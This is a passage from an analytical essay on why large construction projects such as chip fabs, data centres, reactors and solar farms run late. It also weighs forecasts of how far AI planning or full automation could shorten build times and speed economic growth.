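Intel's decisions elsewhere support its explanation that the delay was prudent, though a company might prefer that explanation to admitting construction problems. Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). It also paused Fab 62 in Arizona for a year over demand concerns and restarted work in 2026, with production due by the end of 2028, according to *Intel Resumes Construction on Fab 62 in Chandler, Targets 2028 Production* (Focal News, 2026).

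Intel has not brought its Ohio dates forward, even though chips are scarce. In August 2026 it was still adjusting the schedule to customer demand (Vugrincic, 2026, *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*). In October, EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026) reported that workers had recently installed a major steel truss there.

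### Samsung in Taylor

Samsung announced its chip factory in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to start production in the second half of 2024. By March 2024 the building was about 92% complete, but the company had no major customer for it. In October 2024, Reuters reported that Samsung had postponed deliveries of lithography machines for that reason.

Waiting to install the tools was sensible because they are the largest cost and the right ones depend on what customers want. Samsung had planned a 4-nanometre process for the fab but later switched to 2 nanometres, a newer generation. If it had installed all the tools in 2024, it might have had to replace or convert some of them.

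In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips through 2033. Samsung held a ceremony in April 2026 to mark the arrival of tools, and by September it had started trial production ahead of schedule, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026). In November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) put the start of trials in December. The two reports may refer to different stages. Full production is due in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026).

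If Samsung meets that date, production will start about a year and a half after the contract and roughly two and a half years late. For at least 16 months of that delay, Samsung had a nearly finished building and no major customer. Samsung is already preparing a second fab, and the mayor of Taylor said its foundation work was largely done (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung racing ahead to complete work on its second Texas chip factory*).

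### Three delays with different causes

| First fab | First target | Actual or expected production | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 2024 | Late 2024 | Too few skilled installers |
| Samsung, Texas | Second half of 2024 | Early 2027 | No major customer |
| Intel, Ohio | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | Weak demand and shortage of cash |

The three fabs are late by an average of more than two and a half years. The fab with the clearest shortage of skilled workers still opened in its target year, so counting the whole delay as technical would badly overestimate how long it takes to build a fab.

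The lack of customers had technical causes, though. Intel had fallen behind TSMC in developing new processes, and Samsung had struggled with low yields, so chip designers had good reasons to stay with TSMC. Wei said in July 2026 that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high output now takes five to seven years. The delays in Ohio and Texas are therefore partly evidence of the difficulty of process development, which AI might speed up, but they are little evidence of how fast crews can build and equip a fab.

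### If every chip were already sold

With unlimited orders and money, Samsung could have chosen its tools and installed them as soon as the building was ready, and Intel would not have paused Fab 62. In Ohio, unlimited demand starting now would help less, because the steelwork is still going up. If Intel needed another 18 months to finish the building and a year to get from first tools to production, the Ohio fab could open in 2029, one or two years earlier than planned.

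Chipmakers would also have less reason to doubt their customers' forecasts. Suppose three cloud companies each expect to win half of a market that will need 10 million processors. Together they ask for 15 million, although each forecast may be honest. Wei said that TSMC makes its own judgement of demand for this reason, and checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure chips will not sit in storage. AI planning could spot the double counting. Nobody could know which company would fall short of its forecast, but this would no longer matter in a boom where every chip sold.

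However, other constraints would tighten. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. TSMC said in July 2026 that it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion because it had planned with its suppliers well in advance. But if Intel and Samsung accelerated too, all three would be ordering more machines from ASML. Fabs would also compete with data centres for electricians and for electrical equipment that is already in short supply.

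TSMC said its capacity for packaging, the step that connects finished chips and seals them into working units, was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. The company aims to have advanced packaging in Arizona by 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until then, making more wafers in Arizona may not increase the supply of finished AI processors.

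Permits would take as long as before unless governments changed the rules. VerWey describes a flexible air permit that let Intel make 150 to 200 changes at an Oregon fab without separate approvals if emissions stayed below an agreed limit. The permit saved Intel hundreds of working days. AI could prepare applications faster, but a permit like this makes many of them unnecessary.

Experienced people would also be harder to find in a boom. TSMC eased its shortage in Arizona by sending technicians from Taiwan, where it is now building 13 more chipmaking and packaging plants.

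## Large projects finished quickly

Unfinished designs, scarce workers and late permits recur in the delayed projects, but they might be just as common in projects that finish early. To find out, we need to look at some fast ones. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, says it built its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 working days. In India, the Adani Group built one of the world's largest solar farms in about eight months. Companies like to advertise fast build times, so we should check what each one includes.

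### A data centre in 122 days

According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company was told to expect its Memphis data centre, Colossus, to take 24 months. xAI got about 100,000 processors running in 122 days and doubled that number in 92 days. But the same page gives 276 days from groundbreaking to the full 200,000, so the two advertised figures leave out about two months.

The building was a former Electrolux appliance factory, built with the help of a $97 million state grant, and large water and gas mains already served the site, according to the *2025 xAI Update* (2025) from MLGW, the city's utility. The 122 days therefore covered converting the factory and installing computers. NVIDIA, which supplied the processors, says the computers began training an AI model 19 days after the first rack arrived.

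Electricity took longer. Colossus needed up to 150 megawatts, but the substation next door could supply only 8 megawatts immediately and 50 by August 2024, according to MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024). A larger substation would not be ready until 2025, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that generates the region's electricity, had to approve the extra load. xAI filled the gap with gas turbines. Opponents counted nearly 20 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts, in their *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024).

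xAI applied for air permits about six months after it began running turbines, which eventually numbered as many as 35, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. Local health officials had accepted its argument that turbines on site for less than a year did not need a permit. *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*, from E&E News, reported that the federal Environmental Protection Agency later disagreed. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025, roughly half a year after the application. If xAI had applied in May 2024 and waited as long, it would have had a permit around November, about two months after Colossus started up. Finding turbines with pollution controls might have taken longer.

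Neighbours had to live with pollution from the turbines. Opponents estimated that the turbines could emit 130 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would make them the county's ninth-largest source. Sources disagree about who paid for the grid connection. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* says xAI was paying for all the upgrades, but WREG, a local television station, reported that the utility would spend $760,000 on the old substation and reimburse xAI about $24 million for the new one. *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis* (Sainz, 2025) reports that xAI expected to pay more than $100 million in taxes by 2026.

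xAI built its second Memphis data centre in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months for a similar one, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its turbines stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state regulator treated them as mobile and let them run without permits. There were 69 by August 2026, and few of them had the catalytic equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides.

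Satellite measurements in Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, suggest that after February 2026 the turbines emitted about 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, roughly 19 times what the permit for the site's permanent turbines would imply. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used a list of the turbines instead and got 216 kilograms an hour. They estimated that pollution at that rate causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. If the satellite figure is right and deaths rise in proportion, the number would be about 18.

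A federal judge ruled on 30 October 2026 that the Southaven turbines were not exempt from air permits (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). By then the turbines had been running for about a year.

### A car factory in 168 working days

Tesla's Shanghai factory went from permits to a finished plant in 168 days, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. At five working days a week, that is nearly eight months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a forecast of growth in an automated economy, cites the 168 days as an example of construction in about six months. Tesla's own figure, in its *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019), is 10 months. Crews broke ground in January 2019, and the factory began production by the end of the year.

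Unlike xAI, Tesla started with an empty field, although The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Shanghai "Gigafactory" Revealed* reported that crews had begun preparing the 86-hectare site in December 2018. Tesla had also spent years negotiating. China had required foreign carmakers to work with a local partner or face a 25% import tax, and PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) describes the factory as the first wholly foreign-owned car plant in China.

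Shanghai's government wanted Tesla's factory, granted the permits quickly and taxed its profits at 15% until 2023 instead of the usual 25%. A state-owned company connected it to the grid, and Chinese banks lent much of the money. Tesla was also installing a production line for a car it already made in California, so its engineers knew what had gone wrong the first time. The new line cost about 65% less per unit of capacity than the American one.

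Tesla later built quickly again in the same district. Its battery factory made its first product nine months after construction started, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*.

### A solar farm in eight months

The Adani Group finished its 648-megawatt solar farm at Kamuthi, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, in September 2016. By the company's account, about 8,500 workers installed 2.5 million panels in eight months. The eight months do not include the time spent buying the land, which was mostly dry farmland. India did not require an environmental impact assessment for solar farms, and the state's transmission company provided a high-voltage substation.

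Electricity customers helped pay for the speed. Tamil Nadu offered 7.01 rupees per kilowatt-hour to solar farms that opened by the end of March 2016, which gave Adani a reason to hurry. The lowest bid in an Indian solar auction a year later was 2.44 rupees.

The farm also produces less electricity than its capacity suggests, because the sun doesn't always shine. About ten such farms would match the annual output of Flamanville 3. Ten crews could build them at the same time, given enough land, panels and grid connections, but the connections are often the slowest part. In the United States, a typical power project that opened in 2023 had applied to join the grid nearly five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

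### Why repeated units help

The computers in Memphis and the panels at Kamuthi are examples of modularity, which means building from many repeated units that workers can make, test and install separately. A power plant made of 1,000 equal units, each with its own connection to the grid, would produce half its final output once builders had installed 500, while a half-built reactor would produce nothing. If both took five years to build and the units were installed at a steady pace, the modular plant would have produced the equivalent of two and a half years at full output by the time the reactor started.

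A delay also does less harm when a plant is modular. If the work goes a third slower than planned, the modular plant has two-thirds of its capacity after five years, while the reactor still has none.

Builders of a plant with 1,000 identical units can test the first one before paying for the rest. Later faults usually have little effect on output too. If each unit has an independent 1% chance of failing, about ten will fail and the plant will lose about 1% of its output. If a reactor has 1,000 essential parts with the same chance of failing, at least one will almost certainly fail and keep the reactor from starting. Early testing is so important because a design flaw shared by every unit is more dangerous than independent faults.

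Repetition also gives crews practice. If the labour per unit falls by 10% each time the number built doubles, the fourth unit takes 81% as much labour as the first, and the thousandth takes 35%.

Modularity helps explain why xAI could start before its power supply was ready, while EDF ran into trouble at Flamanville after starting before its design was complete. xAI was installing finished products that it could switch on as electricity became available. At Flamanville, any drawing still missing could require changes to work that crews had already done.

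The overrun statistics fit this explanation, since solar projects have the smallest average overrun and nuclear plants have one of the largest. But solar farms are also simpler and safer than reactors, so modularity may not account for the whole difference. And when all of a solar farm's panels share one substation, the farm delivers no power until the substation works.

### Why the AP1000's modules disappointed

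Westinghouse's AP1000 was supposed to have some of these advantages, but its largest modules, unlike solar panels, were large and few. Each reactor needed one CA20, the module that managers at V.C. Summer chose to lift into place unfinished. Workers welded 72 sections together to make a block as tall as a five-storey building. The four American reactors needed only four CA20s in total, so fabricators had little chance to get better at making them.

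The modules also depended on each other and on the rest of the building. A section could pass inspection at the factory and still not fit its neighbour, and a late module delayed work on the concrete and pipes around it. No module produced electricity on its own, so the builders could not test the whole design until nearly everything was in place.

Building parts of the AP1000 in factories also made its unfinished design more harmful. A crew building a wall on site can often adjust it when a drawing changes, but a factory needs the final dimensions months earlier. Finishing the drawings early with AI would therefore have been more valuable for the AP1000 than for a conventional reactor.

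### Reactors built in series

Whole reactors can also be repeated units, if the same organisation keeps building them. Between 2008 and 2019 a Chinese company built six at Yangjiang, on the country's south coast. The dates in the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database imply these construction times:

| Reactor | First concrete | Months to commercial operation |
|---|---|---|
| Yangjiang 1 | December 2008 | 63 |
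| Yangjiang 2 | June 2009 | 72 |
| Yangjiang 3 | November 2010 | 62 |
| Yangjiang 4 | November 2012 | 52 |
| Yangjiang 5 | September 2013 | 58 |
| Yangjiang 6 | December 2013 | 67 |

Construction took 62 months on average, half as long as at Vogtle, but the times did not fall steadily. The fourth reactor was the fastest. Work on it started just after China lifted the freeze on new reactors that followed the Fukushima accident, so its builders probably had extra time to prepare. The last two reactors used a revised design. Repetition seems to have made construction reliable without making it much faster.

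South Korea had similar results for a while. Its builders started seven reactors of one standard design between 1997 and 2007, and each took about 55 to 62 months. The four reactors of a larger design that they started between 2008 and 2013 took about 98 to 130 months. In 2013 investigators found forged test certificates for control cables, and crews had to replace cables at two of the four. A government elected in 2017 opposed new reactors. AI could have compared the certificates with the laboratories' original results, but it could not have prevented the change of government.

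These figures leave out site preparation and licensing, and they don't cover working hours or audited costs. They also can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of steady political support. American utilities repeated designs in the 1970s and 1980s while the rules kept changing, and their costs rose.

### Could AI make more projects modular?

Managers often treat their project as unlike any other and so fail to learn from earlier ones, a habit Flyvbjerg calls uniqueness bias. AI planning could counter it by searching past designs for parts to reuse. It could also redesign a plant around components that many factories can make.

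However, smaller units tend to cost more for the same total capacity. A common rule of thumb is that the cost of a plant rises with its size to the power of 0.6. On that rule, twelve reactors of 100 megawatts would cost 2.7 times as much as one of 1,200 megawatts. If each doubling of the number built cut the cost by 10%, the small reactors would match the large one's cost per megawatt only at about the 700th unit. Better engineering could lower that number, but buyers would still have to order hundreds of reactors before costs fell that far.

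Cheap design could even reduce repetition. Owners now accept standard products partly because custom engineering is expensive. If AI could design a custom version for every customer overnight, more customers might ask for one, and factories would lose the benefit of making the same product repeatedly.

Some structures are hard to divide. A half-built tunnel can't carry trains. A dam built to half its height in a V-shaped valley holds about an eighth of the water, and the water falls only half as far, so the dam stores about a sixteenth of the energy. A power line needs permission along its whole route. If it crosses the land of 200 owners and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only 13%.

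Planners can sometimes avoid such structures. Batteries can supply power for a few hours in place of a pumped hydroelectric plant like Snowy 2.0, though storing enough energy for a week would cost far more. A data centre can be built closer to a power station instead of waiting for a transmission line.

### Votes against data centres

Modular projects still need sites, and many American towns no longer want data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about them. Only one town sided with the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

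Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that voters in four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and that five other towns banned data centres outright. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reported that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and that opponents cited electricity bills and pollution.

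A measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these towns are not a random sample. The United States has over 19,000 municipalities, so developers can look elsewhere, and AI could help them find sites with spare power and fewer neighbours. But voters can still stop a project that is nearly ready for construction. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a ban that stopped at least one such data centre, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

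AI planning could also reduce some objections, for example by designing quieter cooling or showing residents what a project would do to their bills. Residents would still have to believe the figures, and some would oppose the project anyway. One Wisconsin community now requires voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million. If the next election is six months away, the wait will be longer than the 122 days xAI needed in Memphis.

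## What abundant AI planning would change

A permit, a vote or a late part can delay a project for years. Two forecasts of very fast industrial growth are detailed enough to compare with the record of such delays. In one, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate what AI could achieve by directing human workers. In the other, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow once robots and AI do all the work.

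### Ten times the output from human workers

Davidson and Hadshar think AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would carry phones or other sensors, and AI would watch them and advise each one in real time. The estimate multiplies three gains:

| Source of gain | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | The very best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
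| Better-run firms | About 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as average ones |
| More manual workers | About 2× | People whose office jobs AI takes over could do physical work |

The product is twelve, which they round to ten. They call the work a rough research note and say they are unsure how large the gains would be.

The gain from better-run firms depends most directly on AI planning. A threefold gain is plausible for a badly run site, though a well-run site has less lost time to recover. The power plant workers surveyed around 1980 spent only about 11 hours of a 40-hour week on new work, so eliminating all the waiting and rework would have multiplied output by 3.6.

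Top firms may also have better machines, better locations or higher prices. In a 2019 study of American factories, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues could attribute only about a third of the productivity gap between strong and weak plants to management, research, information technology and workers' education. If AI closed a third of a threefold gap, in proportional terms, firms would become about 1.4 times as productive and the total would be just under sixfold. Davidson and Hadshar allow for some of this by assuming that AI would bring firms to a high standard but not the highest, because it could not quickly replace their equipment.

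Doubling the number of manual workers is the least convincing step for construction. Extra workers need tools, materials and space, and at Crossrail they achieved little. Ten times the output would also need about ten times the steel and cable, unless better design reduced the amounts.

### Doubling every year without human workers

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest growth that every American industry could sustain together if robots and computers replaced all human labour and the economy reinvested everything it made. He assumes no other new technology. He combines government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with records of each industry's buildings and machines to work out how much equipment it takes to make more equipment.

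With factories running around the clock, the result falls as he adds costs and delays:

| Included in the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

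Today's economy grows far more slowly than an automated one would, partly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. If machines could make the workers too, owners could keep reinvesting. Construction would rise from about 5% of output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

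This assumes much more than AI planning does, since with AI planning people still do the physical work. We can't learn from megaprojects whether robots will be able to pull cable or weld pipes. Megaprojects are better evidence about Binder's lags. His figures for capital come from what owners actually spent, so they already include ordinary cost overruns. If AI planning prevented those overruns, growth would be faster than he calculates.

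The economy would also need time to reach this pace, because it now makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then double again in another two.

### How construction lags slow growth

A factory that opens today contains materials that its owner paid for earlier, when the economy was smaller. A one-sector model captures the effect:

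g = k × e^(−gτ)

Here g is the growth rate, k is the growth rate if new capital worked immediately, and τ is the average lag in years between paying for capital and using it. The growth rate appears on both sides because a faster-growing economy loses more by waiting. With k at 0.79 a year, the model gives:

| Average lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.67 | 1.0 years |
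| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 years |

The average lag between spending and use is about half the construction time, because builders spend the money gradually. If a factory takes four years to build, the first concrete is poured four years before it becomes useful, while the last machine is installed shortly before the factory opens. A ten-year average lag therefore implies construction times of about twenty years.

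Flamanville 3 took 17 years from first concrete to the grid, an average lag of about eight and a half years between spending and operation if spending was even. If everything took that long, a fully automated economy would still double in about four years, provided investors kept paying. If everything also needed three and a half times as much capital, roughly the ratio of Flamanville's final cost to its forecast, doubling would take about seven years, compared with 23 years for an economy growing at 3% a year. Under these assumptions, long lags would slow growth a great deal but not end it.

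Binder's full model gives buildings and equipment different lags. A two-year lag on buildings alone lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.49, a smaller drop than in the one-sector model because machines still arrive immediately. Adding a six-month lag on equipment lowers growth further, to 0.46.

As construction lags get longer, building factories faster matters more relative to making them more productive. Doubling k raises the growth rate by 76% with a three-month lag, but by only 28% with a ten-year lag. AI that doubled every factory's output would therefore do little to speed up growth in an economy that took twenty years to build a factory.

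### Three assumptions about building time

Binder thinks robot crews could put up large industrial buildings in three to six months. The most optimistic version of the calculation assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory time and that the fastest builds so far become normal, and it ignores order backlogs.

The argument for ignoring regulation rests on competition between states and between countries. Binder accepts that rules will slow the use of AI but doubts they could stop it, because a state that refused automated factories would lose them to its neighbour, and a country that refused them would fall behind its rivals. xAI's turbines in Mississippi, which ran for about a year without permits, fit this argument.

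But eliminating all regulatory time requires more than a few permissive places. Those places also need power, water, transport and suppliers, and their transmission lines may have to cross land with stricter rules. Growth would also add to the delay. If a county receives 100 applications a year, the most it can review, and the number doubles annually, it will receive 3,200 a year five years later. The county would have to choose between automating the reviews, issuing general permits and no longer checking. Some of those reviews prevent pollution or accidents.

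Regulation could delay projects without slowing growth as much as the model implies. Waiting for a permit ties up little capital if the owner has not ordered anything. Owners who could predict their needs would apply years ahead and start building when the permit came. Delay does more damage when a regulator stops a half-built plant, as happened repeatedly to American reactors in the 1970s.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* supports the second assumption with the example of Tesla's Shanghai factory and the expectation that robots would work day and night and AI would organise deliveries. The factory shows that such speed is physically possible, but record times partly reflect luck and special treatment. Suppose 100 identical factories take 18 months on average, with a standard deviation of four months caused only by luck. The fastest will probably take about eight months, but the next one built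 the same way will still take 18 months on average. Governments also can't prioritise every project.

Automation weakens this objection because a company could copy the software that ran its best crew to every other site, which would give those sites some of what makes that crew exceptional. But the company couldn't copy local advantages such as flat land, an existing power connection or a cooperative mayor.

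Binder excludes backlogs because they measure how long an order waits as well as how long the work takes. The work on a large transformer takes about three months. In his steadily growing economy, suppliers expand in step with demand, so no queue forms. Excluding backlogs is therefore reasonable for his long-run growth rate, but much less reasonable for the first few years, when investors would all want the same machine tools. Binder expects them to bid against each other and push up prices.

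By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group, expects building times for AI companies to lengthen. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing capacity adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Buying processors takes about six months and building a data centre takes one to two years, but capacity at the largest scale would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. If 2025 trends continued, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but the longer lead times delay that to about 2035. Epoch AI says robots and AI-optimised designs could shorten these times, but calls this very speculative. Its estimate is for human builders, so it is better evidence about the years before full automation than about Binder's economy.

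### Growing without reactors and tunnels

Planners trying to grow an economy as fast as possible would avoid most of the projects that overrun worst. If the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 per year, tying up resources for τ years multiplies their cost by e^(0.5τ), because they could have been producing more capital in the meantime.

The six Yangjiang reactors took an average of 62 months each to build, so their capital was tied up for about 31 months on average. At that growth rate, the delay would multiply their cost by 3.6. The solar farm at Kamuthi took eight months, and the delay would multiply its cost by only 1.2. At an interest rate of 5%, the multipliers are 1.14 and 1.02, so investors today have much less reason to care how long construction takes.

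The decades-long life of a reactor would also hardly matter. If future output loses value at 50% a year, the first ten years account for more than 99% of the value of a plant that runs forever, compared with 39% at a rate of 5%. At the higher rate, cheap equipment that wears out in ten years would be a better investment than a reactor designed for sixty. Forethought, the research organisation that interviewed Binder about his forecast, lists the preference for cheap, disposable infrastructure among his main points.

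*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate, before counting construction lags, of 0.79 for an economy powered by today's fossil fuels, 0.50 for one powered by nuclear plants, and 0.45 for one powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Including construction time would probably eliminate nuclear power's small advantage over solar.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of batteries can't make solar power reliable, which is true for factories that run all night. Their owners could buy more batteries, or run the machines mainly in daylight and accept slower growth. In Binder's figures, running factories for today's hours instead of around the clock lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.56, which suggests how much slower growth would be.

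Growing industries could also avoid most tunnels by building on flat land near a port. But London needed Crossrail because millions of people already lived there, and they would still want railways under the city. An economy could therefore double its output of machines every year while its residents waited as long for a new railway as they do now.

Chip factories are harder to avoid, because the robots and data centres need chips. In Binder's table, ten times the robot cost and ten times the computing lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. Growth would still be very fast, with a doubling time of a year and a half, but the loss is larger than Binder implies when he writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

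### Slow adoption and the limits of intelligence

All these calculations assume that AI has already taken over the work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that getting there will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, individual decisions to adopt them, and wider diffusion, which may require changes to firms, customs and laws. They think diffusion is especially slow where mistakes could kill people, a category that includes reactors and tunnels.

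They write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that better AI would not remove these barriers. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious. In a presentation with the same title as the essay, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

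Binder replies that advanced AI would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways, and points out that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He also argues that a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for a long-run forecast, but less helpful for predicting the first five years after human-level AI arrives.

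The comparison with skilled workers is apt, but it supports both sides. A new engineer can start quickly, yet still needs access to the drawings and permission to change them. EDF's project managers kept the steam-line problem from the company's own licensing staff, so an AI in the licensing office would not have known about it either. New firms can avoid such habits by organising around AI from the start, and competition from them would then put pressure on older firms. Nobody can compete with the local grid operator or the nuclear regulator in the same way.

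Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic about AI but also expects limits. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how much being smarter helps with a given task. More pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that can limit the value of intelligence:

- **The speed of the outside world:** hardware, materials and people respond at their own pace, and some experiments have to follow one another.
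- **Missing data:** clever physicists can't choose between theories without a bigger particle accelerator.
- **Complexity:** some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans:** laws, habits and governments are hard to change, and an AI that respected people would not ignore them.
- **Physical laws:** chips can hold only so many transistors, for example.

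Most of these limits have counterparts in the megaprojects. Nobody had measured the carbon in Flamanville's vessel, large forgings cool slowly, and hospitals in England would not give up their own systems. Amodei adds that many limits weaken with time because intelligence can find workarounds, such as EDF's pipe-welding robots and Canada's reactor without heavy forgings. But workarounds take years to develop and prove, so a project already under construction may finish before it can use one.

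Nuclear power is held back partly by regulation or misplaced fears, as Amodei says, but also by problems like the faulty cables and failed components at Vogtle. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), an economist's reply on Marginal Revolution, largely accepts Amodei's framework but argues that human imperfections and existing laws and institutions will slow progress more than he thinks.

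### Bottleneck tasks

Economists make a related argument about tasks that AI can't do. If production needs every task, the slowest ones limit the total. For a single project, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose AI makes part of the critical path ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged:

| Share of time AI can't shorten | Overall speed-up | Speed-up if the rest were instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
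| 20% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 20× |

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies this reasoning to the whole economy. He calls such tasks weak links and argues that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. The gains from automation therefore arrive gradually, as each task passes from people to machines that improve faster.

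The resulting forecasts are far below Binder's. Their paper has output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become visible some time after 2100 (quoted in Coey, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026). In their fastest scenario, which assumes that everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, and objects that the economists assume the set of tasks is fixed and automation comes too late. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how general AI will become.

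Binder has a different answer. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects that someone would have automated the last task by then.

Binder's answer works if people can change jobs quickly. They could probably learn to plug in cables or carry parts with AI guidance. A former accountant would need much longer to qualify as a nuclear welder, and Siemens could not find enough testers for Crossrail in a country with millions of technical workers. The answer also addresses only a shortage of workers. Twenty times as many people would not make concrete harden sooner or a planning committee decide faster.

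Binder treats a forecast of slow growth as a prediction that full automation won't happen, and he and the economists are closer on this point than they appear from their numbers. He calculates what would follow from full automation. Vasco Grilo, introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is.

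### Trials and announcements

People already use AI tools for planning and permits, but few published results measure how much time the tools save on a whole project. The rewrites of Bun and Copilot are still better evidence of what AI can do, because the rewritten programs exist and pass their tests.

Three British councils have tried Extract, an AI tool that turns old planning records and maps into digital data. The government reported in June 2025 that the tool took about three minutes per record, compared with the one or two hours staff usually needed. Digitising records is a narrow task that not every planning decision requires, so approvals won't speed up as much.

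In 2026 OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested AI agents on drafting sections of federal environmental reviews. They estimated that the agents could cut drafting time by up to 15%. According to Epoch AI, these reviews took an average of about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. If drafting took a third of that time, a 15% saving would shorten the review by less than three months. Newer models might draft faster, but consultation and field surveys would still take most of the time.

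So far, organizations have mainly announced plans to use AI in nuclear licensing and construction. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft said they would use AI to assemble the engineering and safety reports that licence applications require. Westinghouse and Google had already announced a plan to use AI to prepare work packages for building AP1000s. Cheaper paperwork would help, given the three-inch binders at V.C. Summer. To measure the effect, these organizations would have to compare similar applications or work packages prepared with and without AI, and count the errors that reviewers and crews found later.

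Design checking is at a similar stage. In April 2025 California announced that Los Angeles would get AI software from Archistar to check plans for rebuilding houses destroyed in that January's fires. Checking a house against a building code is much simpler than checking whether 50 smoke zones in an airport terminal work together. On building sites, the American power company AES has said that a robot it developed can install solar panels in about half the time and at half the cost. A solar farm is the easiest kind of site for a robot because the ground is open and the thousands of panels are identical.

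Project scheduling is harder to test. A software company can show that AI produced a plan 10% shorter than the original, but a shorter plan does not guarantee a shorter project, as Crossrail's managers discovered. Researchers could ask an AI to forecast the length of finished projects, but its training data may include the outcomes. A fair test would record the AI's forecasts for projects that are just starting, along with the owner's forecasts and forecasts based on a reference class, and later compare them with how long the projects took. Even if the AI's forecasts were more accurate, that would not prove that it could finish the work sooner. Testing that would require some projects to follow the AI's schedule and similar ones to go without it.

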